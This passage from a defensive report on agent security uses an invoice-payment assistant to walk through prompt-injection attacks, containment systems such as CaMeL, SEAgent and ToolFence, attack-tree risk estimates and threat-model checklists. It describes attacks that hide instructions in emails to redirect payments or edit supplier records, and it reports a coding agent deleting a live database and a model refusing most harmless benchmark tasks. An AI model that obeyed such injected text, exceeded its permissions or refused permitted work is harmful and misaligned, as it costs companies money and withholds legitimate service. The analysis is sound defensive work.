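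Without such a policy, the money goes to the thief even though the plan is correct. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the same kind of failure with a smart lock. A homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID, and CaMeL followed the right steps but let the attacker in. A policy against using IDs from messages would have prevented this, but it would also have locked out the daughter.

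CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A malicious instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The second agent then put the summary into a sentence asking the third to send it. The third agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well as the coworker.

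They call this boundary laundering and prove that it can happen in almost any hierarchy of such agents that handles untrusted data. Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, with software that keeps data from a tool out of the instruction. The company would need the same separation if the invoice assistant passed its work to a payments agent.

### Blocking forbidden flows

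Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that the programs running under them cannot change. Ji and colleagues apply this to agents in a system called SEAgent, which restricts where information may flow:

1. The company labels each tool in advance. The labels record what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or runs something, how sensitive the action is, and whether the results are private or trustworthy.
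2. While the agent works, software draws a graph of where information has come from and which tools the agent wants to use next.
3. Before each call, the software compares the path with the company's rules. One rule refuses any path from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that makes important changes.
4. The most specific matching rule allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

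The hidden instruction fails at step 3 because the path runs from an email, through the assistant, to an edit of the supplier's record. The same rule would stop the payment, but it would also stop every legitimate payment, since all the invoices arrive by email.

To get any work done, the company would have to make an exception or label "propose a payment" as unimportant because the clerk reviews each proposal. In July that label would be wrong for every invoice under £2,000, and the thief's payment would go through. The company would have to revisit the labels whenever the approval rules change.

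Checking individual values avoids much of this problem. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a certain bill, while an attacker's text elsewhere proposes paying the same amount to someone else. A check on only the tool and the amount would allow the attacker's payment, because both are correct. ToolFence records in advance where the recipient's details must come from, then checks the details against that source before the money moves.

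The invoice assistant would have to take account numbers only from the supplier's record, and nothing in an email could change that record. These two rules would stop the thief's first two tricks without affecting honest payments. Both are needed, because a thief who could edit the record could make the false number look trustworthy.

### The Rule of Two

A company can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) without a special interpreter or a graph. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

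- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property includes any change the agent can make, so it also covers false payments.

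The July assistant has all three properties, and the company would have to remove one:

| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What happens to the malicious invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads email only from trusted senders | It never reaches the model, unless the thief controls a trusted mailbox |
| Sensitive access | It has no access to the supplier records or payment system | The worst result is a false summary |
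| Ability to act | It only makes proposals, and the clerk approves every payment and edit | It stops at the clerk, if the clerk notices |

The last option keeps most of the assistant's usefulness but requires abolishing the small-payment rule and relying on a tired reviewer again. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that its rule is hard to apply to background work where nobody is available to approve anything.

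Splitting the work between sessions may help. One session could read the invoice and fill in a form, and a fresh session could compare the form with the supplier records. The form should have only fields that ordinary software can check, such as an amount and an invoice number, because a free-text box could carry the thief's instruction into the second session, much as the summary did between Peters-Gill's agents.

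### What containment costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger drop in task performance. Li and colleagues used the model Qwen3-max to test several defences, including PromptArmor, which removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. The last column covers AgentLAB, a separate benchmark with attacks that unfold over many steps.

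| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| PromptArmor | 63.2% | 0.8% | 60.3% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 29.4% |

On a sample of tasks, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an unprotected agent, and ToolFence took 1.6 times as long. ToolFence is Li and colleagues' own system, so an independent test would be useful. The AgentLAB figures are a reason not to treat a 0% result on one benchmark as immunity, whether for a containment system or a model.

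CaMeL reduces task completion more for some models than for others. In tests with five models on industrial tasks that several agents shared, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Closing the gap between agents reduced those two models' completion rates by less than one further point. A better planner is presumably more likely to write a program that works without seeing the data first. CaMeL also requires somebody to describe the format of each tool's results in advance, because the planner cannot look at a result and adjust.

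SEAgent appears to interfere less with an agent's ordinary work. It stopped every attack on AgentDojo, where 39% succeeded against an unprotected agent. On a different set of tasks, it got 68.3% of tool calls right with its memory component switched on, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. In a version of those tasks without the memory component, it wrongly blocked no tasks that used one or two tools and two tasks (about 5%) that used more, both because Wikipedia was labelled untrustworthy.

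But Ji and colleagues measured security and usefulness on different benchmarks. A rule that blocked all work based on outside text would score perfectly on security, and the usefulness benchmark might not show how much work the rule prevented. A company would need to test both on its own invoices. It would also need people to check the labels. In the experiments, a language model drafted the labels and the researchers corrected them.

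### What still gets through

The bill for undelivered paper passes every check on where data came from, because the amount has to come from the invoice and the assistant is meant to pay suppliers. If the other two tricks fail, the money goes to the real supplier and the thief gains nothing. But a dishonest supplier could send the same bill and keep the £1,900. The company needs to check whether the claim is true by matching the invoice to a delivery.

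Bhattarai and Vu's work has the same gap. They guarantee only that forbidden actions are blocked, and they note that a user who is allowed to send email can still send something harmful.

Containment also fails if the rules permit too much. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. Wang, Li and Tian attribute this to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. The sandbox did not block the deletion because its rules allowed it.

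Writing good security rules is hard for both people and models. Wang, Li and Tian cite a system in which a language model wrote the rules and missed almost 30% of the ones needed. Yan found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) that people who write their own rules mostly choose "ask", so whether a rule limits harm depends on what they decide when asked.

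Good rules can also weaken as users add exceptions. When SEAgent prompts the user about a blocked action, the user can permanently allow that pattern, and the exception then takes priority over the general rules. A clerk who did this for an honest change of bank details might also let the thief's change through. Only the administrator should be able to create such exceptions, and they should expire.

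### Do better models make containment unnecessary?

The case for relying on better models is stronger than it was a year ago. Attacks that used to succeed routinely now almost always fail against the best models, even without labels or policies. For an agent that summarises public reports, where a mistake does little harm, preventing a very rare attack isn't worth completing 13 fewer tasks in every hundred.

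However, a model that resists attacks can also refuse harmless tasks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks when no attack was present. The tasks came from MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo for systems of several agents. The researchers suspect that the model had come to associate this benchmark with attacks, so its refusal rate in ordinary work may be far lower.

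Containment matters because even an attack that rarely succeeds can harm many companies when it is repeated at scale. If a thief sends the same invoice to 100,000 companies and 0.09% of attempts succeed, about 90 companies lose money. The actual number could be much higher or lower because many companies use the same model, so a wording that deceives one company's assistant will probably deceive others with a similar setup. The thief can also test wordings on a private copy of the product before sending anything.

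Containment also limits harm unrelated to prompt injection, such as an agent's own mistakes. It may also help with a poisoned model, because tests of resistance to injected text would normally miss a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain. How much it helps depends on the design. CaMeL trusts its planning model, so a backdoor in the planner could put a harmful step in the program, and only the policy check before each tool call could stop it.

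Better models may make the choice less stark, since the strongest ones lost the least performance under CaMeL. The companies that make the models also do not treat a model's resistance to deception as sufficient. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds, and notes that a valid credential does not show which actions somebody has authorised.

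The sensible amount of containment depends on the worst thing the agent can do and whether anyone can undo it. An accounts office probably doesn't need all of CaMeL, but its payment system should at least refuse any account number that did not come from a confirmed supplier record, and its assistant should not be able to edit bank details. These two limits would hardly slow ordinary work, because a legitimate invoice rarely requires the assistant to pay an unconfirmed account or change bank details.

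## What does a full threat model of one system look like?

Suppose the company with the invoice assistant does its first full threat model on 1 July, a few days before the thief writes about a supplier's new name and bank. The office manager, the clerk, the treasurer and the engineer who maintains the assistant set aside an afternoon for the four questions. They worry most about payment fraud. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier by email, often to redirect a payment. The FBI puts US losses from it at $3 billion for 2025.

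### What are we working on?

Microsoft advises teams to model a system as it operates, not as the design documents describe it. The team follows three recent invoices from the inbox to the bank: a routine one, one from a new supplier, and one from a supplier whose account has changed. They find two changes that are missing from the diagram they drew in January. The assistant now writes to the supplier records as well as reading them, and a bank service that compares names has replaced a telephone call.

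The team lists the assets next:

- the company's money
- correct bank details for every supplier, kept private from the others
- a decision log and a model that reflect what the clerk really judged to be right
- the ability to pay honest suppliers on time
- a record of who approved what

Microsoft also suggests asking which actions the system should never take. The team writes down two and finds that the assistant can already do both. It can cause a payment to an account that no person has confirmed, and it can change bank details because of an email.

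| Flow | Route | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Supplier to assistant | Emails and invoices |
| F2 | Supplier records to assistant, and back | Bank details and history one way, edits the other |
| F3 | Clerk to stored corrections to assistant | Notes for later invoices |
| F4 | Assistant to clerk to payment system | Proposals above £2,000, or from unknown suppliers |
| F5 | Clerk to decision log to monthly retraining | Examples of approved and rejected proposals |
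| F6 | Assistant to small-payment rule to payment system | Proposals of up to £2,000 from known suppliers |
| F7 | Payment system to bank | The payee's name and account number, then the money |

The team draws four trust boundaries: where email enters the assistant's input (F1), where anything enters a store that later decisions rely on (F2, F3 and F5), where a proposal reaches the clerk or the rule (F4 and F6), and where money leaves (F7).

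### What can go wrong?

The team asks three sets of questions at each boundary. None of the questions are specific to invoices, so another team could use them unchanged.

Who could alter what the system learns or recalls?

- Whose text can reach this point, and who else could write under that name?
- Does the system save any of it, and for how long?
- Which later decisions will rely on it, and will they show where it came from?
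- If it proved false in six months, could we find and undo everything based on it?

Who could mislead the reviewer?

- Which person or program approves things here, and what can they see when they decide?
- Who wrote each item they see?
- How many requests have they already answered today?
- Which fact could they check without relying on whoever is asking?

What can the system do now that it could not do last quarter?

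- Which tools, credentials and data sources have we added, and have we removed any?
- Which approvals have become automatic, and which checks have we replaced?
- What is the worst thing that can happen here without a person deciding, and what was the answer three months ago?
- Would our logs let us reconstruct it afterwards?

The last of these comes from Dutta and Moharir, whose own review questions also cover what an agent can do without a human and which outside systems it can affect. The team's answers fit in one table:

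| Boundary | Altering what it learns or recalls | Misleading the reviewer | New authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email enters | Anyone can write, and a thief in a supplier's mailbox looks genuine | Nobody reviews email before the assistant reads it | None |
| Something enters a store | The assistant can save a new account number because of an email | The clerk chose "don't ask again" in March, so nobody reviews edits | Changing any supplier's name and bank details |
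| A proposal meets the clerk or the rule | A wrong approval becomes a training example | The clerk sees the account in the record, but not that it changed yesterday | Payments of up to £2,000 skip the clerk, even to a changed account |
| Money leaves | The bank compares the account with a name the assistant can edit | A thief can supply both names | No telephone call before the first payment |

The right-hand column contains the whole July theft. A strict comparison with the previous quarter would have missed part of it, because the assistant gained its power over the records in February and March. A first review should go back to the day the system was deployed.

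Microsoft recommends a different approach to the first boundary for its Payables Agent, which also reads suppliers' invoices. It advises using a mailbox that suppliers can't write to, so that employees forward the invoices and are the first to look for fraud. That adds a reviewer, but at up to 100 emails a day, this reviewer could easily get tired too.

The team can check its list against other people's examples. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, works through an agent that handles expense claims in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025). According to the summary in Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies*, the agent may apply an outdated copy of the expenses policy, or go straight from gathering data to approval without validating anything. The team had considered neither possibility, so it adds the threat that an invoice reaches the payment system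 without the name check, and a task for the engineer to find out whether the software allows that.

### Putting numbers on one chain

The alternatives in an attack tree are its OR branches, and the conditions that must all hold are its AND branches.

The chance that all the AND branches succeed is the product of their probabilities, provided that each is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the OR branches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all of them fail, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)….

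The team builds a tree for a payment that the clerk reviews:

- The company pays a thief's account in a given year (AND)
  - A false account enters the supplier records: 0.10 (OR)
    - the assistant writes it because of a deceptive email: 0.07
    - an employee types it in after a deceptive email or call: 0.02
    - an insider, or somebody with a stolen login, alters the record: 0.01
  - The assistant uses it in a proposal before anyone corrects it: 0.5
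  - The clerk approves the proposal: 0.864

All of these figures are illustrative. Only the last is based on a measurement, from an experiment in which Anthropic's testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Those were commands on a programmer's screen, so the result may not apply to invoices.

The chance that at least one of the three ways in works is 1 − (0.93 × 0.98 × 0.99), or about 0.10. The chance of the whole chain is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.864 = 0.043, or about once in 23 years. The clerk's first look matters most, because if the clerk misses the false account, the next invoice will arrive with a successful payment in its history. If the clerk catches it, somebody will presumably correct the record.

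The team can now change one part of the tree at a time:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk reviews the payment | 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.864 | 0.043 |
| A second, equally tired clerk reviews it too | 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.864 × 0.864 | 0.037 |
| The assistant cannot edit bank details | 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.864 | 0.013 |
| Someone calls the supplier, which catches 90% of what the clerk misses | 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.864 × 0.1 | 0.0043 |
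| A standing approval skips the clerk | 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.05 |

The thief chooses the amount on the invoice, so 0.05 is the right figure for the system as it stands on 1 July. The clerk's review lowers it only to 0.043. If the company brought back the call, skipping the clerk would raise the chance from 0.0043 to 0.005, so the company could keep its small-payment rule.

Calling also takes less time than having a second clerk look at every invoice. If 40 suppliers change banks in a year and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take less than seven hours in total.

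A tree of fixed probabilities doesn't show how thieves adapt. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives the example of a safe whose owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe costs $80,000 instead of $20,000. The thief then switches to threats, which are now the cheapest attack at $60,000. Likewise, if the assistant can no longer edit bank details, more thieves will try to trick an employee. If that doubled the probability on the employee branch to 0.04, the chance of a successful attack per year would be 0.021 instead of 0.013.

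### How the three threats combine

The same arithmetic shows the combined effect of the five decisions made since January, each of them reasonable. In January, the assistant could not edit records, the clerk reviewed payments to changed accounts, and somebody telephoned the supplier. The chance of the theft was then 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.864 × 0.1, or 0.0013. Letting the assistant edit bank details raised it to 0.0043, and letting small payments to changed accounts skip the clerk raised it to 0.005. Replacing the call with the bank's check raised it to 0.05, nearly 40 times the January figure, if the check never catches a thief who has supplied both names.

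Authority drift therefore made poisoning easier and then removed the reviewers who might have caught it. Poisoning also misleads the clerk who does review a payment. An unfamiliar account number in an email might look suspicious, but once it is in the supplier's record, the screen shows it as the supplier's own.

The 0.5 and the 0.864 can also rise after the first payment, because the clerk's approval becomes part of the next retraining data and the supplier's payment history. A figure from July may therefore be too low by December.

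### When the checks are not independent

The 0.037 for two clerks assumes that the second is no more likely to miss a false account because the first one did. That is doubtful, since both look at the same screen. Engineers who study human error in nuclear power stations have a standard way to allow for this. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write it as a single formula. If a check would miss a share *k* of cases on its own, its miss rate after an earlier check has failed is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* runs from 0 for full independence to 1 for complete dependence. The standard method allows five values of *a*:

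| Degree of dependence, *a* | Two clerks | One clerk and a call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.037 | 0.0043 |
| 0.05 (low) | 0.038 | 0.0063 |
| 1/7 (moderate) | 0.038 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 (high) | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| 1 (complete) | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The call is valuable only as long as it fails for different reasons from the clerk, so dependence between the two can make it useless. Dependence makes little difference to the value of the second clerk's check, which adds little anyway.

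Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a basis for the intermediate values, which analysts have used for over four decades. Their estimates, from eight pairs of actions by students on a reactor simulator, ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on one or two cases in which both actions failed, so the company can't look up the right value for a telephone call.

The threat model can cover what would link the two errors. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) argues that successive errors are connected when people keep the same mistaken picture of the situation. A different crew may share that picture, so changing crews doesn't necessarily break the connection. New information can break it, unless people explain it away. A second clerk gets no new information, but a supplier who says "we haven't changed banks" provides some.

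This depends on who calls whom. CBS News reports that in a fraud against the city of Baltimore, someone claiming to be a supplier's chief financial officer phoned the finance department to support a request to change accounts. The city sent $376,213 two days after the request. Neither an incoming call nor a call to a number in a record that the assistant can edit verifies such a request, so the company has to call the number in the original contract.

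A related error is to treat two branches as independent when they share a step. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* stresses that the right calculation depends on whether branches share steps. Suppose the company confirmed changes by email instead, and that a thief has a 0.1 chance of taking over a supplier's mailbox in a year. With the mailbox, the thief has a 0.5 chance of sending a convincing request and a 0.5 chance of answering the confirmation convincingly. Including the takeover, each branch has a 0.05 chance of success, and multiplying the two gives 0.0025. But the thief needs only one takeover for both, so the true figure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, ten times as high.

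With OR branches, a shared step has the opposite effect, so assuming independence overstates the probability. If two alternative attacks from that mailbox each have a chance of 0.05, the formula for independent branches gives 0.098, but the true figure is 0.075. A team that finds the same condition in two places should factor it out and count it once.

### Limiting the loss

Some defences reduce the money lost to a false payment without making one less likely. Suppose a thief's account would collect £20,000 on average before the real supplier complained about unpaid bills. If the chance of this happening is 0.05 a year, the expected loss is £1,000 a year.

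The small-payment rule does not prevent a loss of that size, because the thief can send ten invoices for £2,000 each. A cap has to limit the total paid to one account. If the payment system allowed no more than £4,000 to any account in the weeks after the account changed, the expected loss would fall to £200, although the thief would succeed just as often.

A delay works in much the same way. The company could approve a payment to a changed account as usual but hold the money for a week. If someone discovered half the frauds during that week, the expected loss would halve to £500. Honest suppliers who change banks would wait a week longer, which most would probably accept once.

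Stopping money before it leaves is much safer than trying to recover it afterwards. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 cases in 2025, involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and froze 58% of the money. Those are only the cases that reached the team, and many victims will do worse. In Baltimore, the thief's account held $38,730 when the bank froze it, about a tenth of what the city had sent.

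### Do the guesses change the ranking?

Nobody should believe a figure like 0.0043 in itself. The team needs to know whether the order of the defences would survive if the guesses were badly wrong, so it halves and doubles each one:

| Guess changed | Clerk alone | Second clerk | No bank-detail edits | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.0043 |
| False account enters, or assistant uses it: half | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.0065 | 0.0022 |
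| The same: double | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.026 | 0.0086 |
| Entry through the assistant: half | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.0028 |
| The same: double | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.013 | 0.0072 |
| Clerk's miss rate: half | 0.022 | 0.0093 | 0.0065 | 0.0022 |
| The same: raised to 1, the maximum | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.0050 |
| Call's miss rate: half | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.0022 |
| The same: double | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.0086 |

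The call ranks first in every row, and the second clerk never ranks above third. The first two steps of the chain multiply every option equally, so errors in them cannot change the ranking. If the checks are independent, a second clerk beats the call only when a clerk misses fewer false accounts than the call does. For that to happen, a clerk would have to catch more than 90% of false accounts, or the call would have to miss more than 86% of them.

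Other evidence on reviewers suggests a lower miss rate for the clerk. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a developer's blog post on scalex.dev, draws on 40,000 plays of an online game about approving commands. At a miss rate of one in three, the chance per year would be 0.017 with one clerk, 0.0056 with two, and 0.0017 with one clerk and a call.

The ranking for second place is less certain. If the clerk's miss rate and the assistant's share of the entries are both half of what the team guessed, the second clerk (0.0059) narrowly beats removing the permission to edit (0.0065). The call also loses first place if dependence is "high", because it then gives 0.024, which is worse than the 0.013 for removing the permission.

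The team therefore chooses both the call and the removal, which work at different points in the chain. Together they reduce the chance to 0.0013 for payments the clerk reviews and 0.0015 for those that skip the clerk.

### Did we do a good enough job?

A planned defence needs to be tested. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested a small chatbot that reads customers' emails, using 50 hostile prompts three times each. They then removed markup from the emails, put markers around each email to separate it from the instructions, and tested again. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. Testing before and after a repair is worth copying, but the second round should include attacks written with the repair in mind.

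Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's risk scores are less useful. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. The repair halved the score, from 20 to 10, while the measured success rate fell by more than four-fifths. They acknowledge that such scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement.

The invoice team ends the afternoon with one page:

| Threat | Evidence | Defence | Owner | Test |
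|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays a thief's account | An email can lead to a payment with no person deciding | The assistant loses the power to edit bank details. Someone calls the number in the contract before the first payment to a changed account, whatever the amount. | Treasurer | Request a false change under a real supplier's name, using an account the company owns |
| The company pays for goods that never arrived | Nothing compares invoices with deliveries | Software matches each invoice to an order and a delivery | Accounts manager | Submit two false bills, one below £2,000 and one above |
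| A false note affects later invoices | Stored corrections do not show their source | Software labels each note with its source and keeps notes separate by supplier | Engineer | Plant a harmless note in one invoice and look for its effects on others |
| Wrong approvals train the model | The log includes invoices that nobody matched to a delivery | Only matched invoices enter the training data, and the engineer keeps every earlier model | Engineer | Restore last month's model and time how long it takes |
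| The clerk approves a false proposal | Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands | Changed accounts appear on a separate screen, with the date and source of the change | Office manager | Insert false proposals at different hours and count refusals |
| Authority grows unnoticed | Five changes since January, each with a different person deciding | Standing approvals expire after 30 days, and the payment system refuses any unconfirmed account | Finance director | Compare rules and permissions with the last version, then try to pay an unconfirmed account |

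Each threat has one owner, because five people made the changes that led to the theft and none of them was responsible for the result. An employee and a supplier who conspire could still defeat most of these checks. The team records this risk and accepts it for now, because the office is too small to divide the work further.

A few successful tests are only weak evidence that the call is reliable. If the company sends four false changes a year and the call catches all four, the true miss rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The company would need 29 successes in a row to support the claim that the call catches at least 90% of false changes. Quarterly tests are still worth doing, because the company would quickly find out if people had stopped making the calls.

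### Events that reopen the threat model

The page describes the system on one day. Dutta and Moharir warn that an agent's authority can change while its model, its code and its list of software components all appear the same. The team therefore agrees in advance which events will send it back to the questions:

| Event | Example | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or wider credential | The assistant gets permission to send email | Trace what the tool could do in combination with each existing one |
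| A new data source or longer memory | The assistant looks up new suppliers online | Ask who could alter what it learns or recalls |
| A wider approval rule | The limit rises, or somebody drops an exception | Recalculate the tree without the reviewer |
| A replacement for a check | A bank service takes over from a telephone call | Ask who controls each of the facts it compares |
| A new model or an altered tool description | The vendor releases an update | Repeat every test on the page |
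| More work for a reviewer | Invoices double at the end of the year | Repeat the clerk's test at the busiest hour |
| An incident, near miss or failed test | A supplier asks why nobody has paid | Follow the payment backwards and revise the guesses |

People who make such changes seldom think of them as security decisions. The accounts manager, for example, dropped the 90-day exception in May to clear a backlog. The company adds a question to its ordinary change form: "After this, can money move or a record change with fewer people deciding?" If the answer is yes, the request goes to the treasurer before the change takes effect.

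Saving an approval takes only a click, so it bypasses the form. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips approval requests. The engineer therefore sets the invoice software to notify the treasurer whenever anyone saves an approval.

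## How well do the published methods, threat lists and rules find real attacks?

The invoice team found one of its threats, a payment that skips the name check, only by reading someone else's worked example. Many publications offer this kind of help, but far fewer studies have measured whether it helps teams find attacks they would otherwise have missed.

### Lists, catalogues and methods

OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks each. The list for language-model applications, last revised on 3 August 2026, covers a model used as a component of other software. The other list, from December 2025, covers agents. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, says that many real incidents fall on the border between the two and that OWASP advises teams to read both.

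MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. It groups the techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining access or stealing data. NIST AI 100-2 defines the main kinds of attack on machine learning and sorts them by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. Both help a team name a threat and look up how it works. But Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz object that ATLAS contains no steps for assessing a system, and they designed their own method, STRIDE-AI, to provide them.

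STRIDE-AI keeps the six STRIDE categories but redefines each for AI systems. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) leaves the six unchanged and adds a seventh for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. The paper also mentions an older, different method called STRIDE-AI, so a reference to that name needs checking. MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the other agents it interacts with. A team then looks for threats within each layer and between layers. OWASP used MAESTRO in the guide that describes the expense-claims agent.

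The table shows where each one puts the three threats that matter most for the invoice assistant.

| Resource | Poisoning | Manipulated reviewers | Growing authority | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM list | Data and model poisoning | Nearest is misinformation | Excessive agency | How authority builds up |
| OWASP's agent list | Memory and context poisoning | Human-agent trust exploitation | Identity and privilege abuse | No separate entry for training data |
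| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for poisoning training data | Nearest is phishing | Privilege escalation | Growth without an attacker |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A main class of attack | No class of its own | No class of its own | Most of the people and permissions around a model |
| STRIDE-AI | Tampering | No category | No category | Ordinary permissions |
| ASTRIDE | The added agent category | No category | Elevation of privilege | Whatever the diagram leaves out |
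| MAESTRO | The data layer | No layer of its own | Escalation between layers | Slow change in approval rules |

Every row includes poisoning, but a team may have to check several entries to find all of it. In OWASP's LLM list, a poisoned decision log comes under data and model poisoning, while a false note in the assistant's memory comes partly under prompt injection. Poisoned search results come under weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrieval software compares. A downloaded model with a backdoor could come under supply chain.

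Reviewers get less attention, and OWASP's LLM list used to cover them better. Its 2023 edition had an entry called "overreliance", but according to Respan, OWASP later renamed it "misinformation", which shifted the focus from what users do to what the model produces. OWASP's agent list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, returns to the subject and describes agents whose confident, polished explanations led people to approve harmful actions. That description covers a clerk deceived by the assistant, but not one who is tired or pressured by a thief on the telephone. OWASP's longer catalogue of agent threats does have an entry for overwhelming a human reviewer with requests.

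The closest match for growing authority is excessive agency, which OWASP traces to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. A team checking the invoice assistant for these in July would have found all three. But the entry describes the authority a system has when someone checks it. Nothing in the table would have prompted the treasurer in June to ask how the previous four changes had affected the importance of the telephone call.

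STRIDE-AI addresses the problem less directly than STRIDE, the method it adapts. It redefines elevation of privilege as getting past a model's safety training, so a team relying on its table would ask about jailbreaks but might never ask who can edit bank details.

Its scoring can also put a threat that the table has identified low on the list. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give poisoned weights as their example of the lowest likelihood, 1. Even with the maximum impact, 5, the threat scores only 5, which is "low" on their scale. A company that works through its threats from the highest score down might never get to a backdoor in the model that approves its payments.

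### Votes against recorded incidents

OWASP used to rank its LLM list only by a vote of practitioners. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that for the 2026 edition, OWASP also gathered records of 7,714 incidents, and that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort by risk. The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. According to the software security company ReversingLabs, OWASP built automated classifiers to sort them.

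The vote still made up three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter. The project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but they wanted the data to change a risk's rank where the two clearly differed.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First | Outside the top ten |
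| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | High | High |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | High | High |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom | Near the top |

The weights alone do not explain how prompt injection stayed first. It came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident record, so a weighted average of its ranks would have been at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came third on both measures would have scored 3 and finished ahead of it. OWASP must have combined something finer than ranks, such as the size of each risk's lead in the vote, or else made an allowance for incidents missing from the record.

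OWASP believes that incidents are missing from public databases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the report's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this the defence effect. The explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection, so a low count cannot confirm it.

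There are other reasons to expect a low count even where the defences fail. The victim may never notice the attack, since the log records only an authorised action, and one who does notice may have no duty to publish anything.

OWASP's category definitions could also lower the count. Respan explains that excessive agency covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave. If an email tricks an agent into deleting files, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under prompt injection, based on its cause, or under excessive agency, based on its effect.

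An invented calculation shows how large the combined effect could be. Suppose prompt injection and wrong answers each cause 100 harmful events in a year:

| Step | Prompt injection | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 100 | 100 |
| Victims notice | 50 | 90 |
| Someone publishes a report | 10 | 45 |
| The classifier files it under this risk | 5 | 45 |

The two risks do equal harm, but one has nine times as many records. Nobody has measured these shares, so they are guesses, and different guesses could make the gap smaller or larger. The example still shows why a raw count is a poor way to compare a hidden attack with a mistake everybody can see.

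It also suggests some caution about misinformation's high rank in the record. A database of AI harm is likely to contain many wrong answers because journalists and users can spot them. Still, practitioners may well underrate the risk. Invicti points out that an agent can act on a wrong answer. The vote may reflect an earlier time, when a person usually read the answer first.

Excessive agency moved up the list because the vote and the incident record both supported a higher place. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, says that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but agents with memory and tools had become normal by 2026. The record counts incidents without adjusting for the number of agents in use, so this growth would raise the count even if each agent had become safer. The vote and the record together are therefore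 good evidence that excessive agency now causes a lot of harm, but weak evidence that any particular agent is more dangerous than it was last year.

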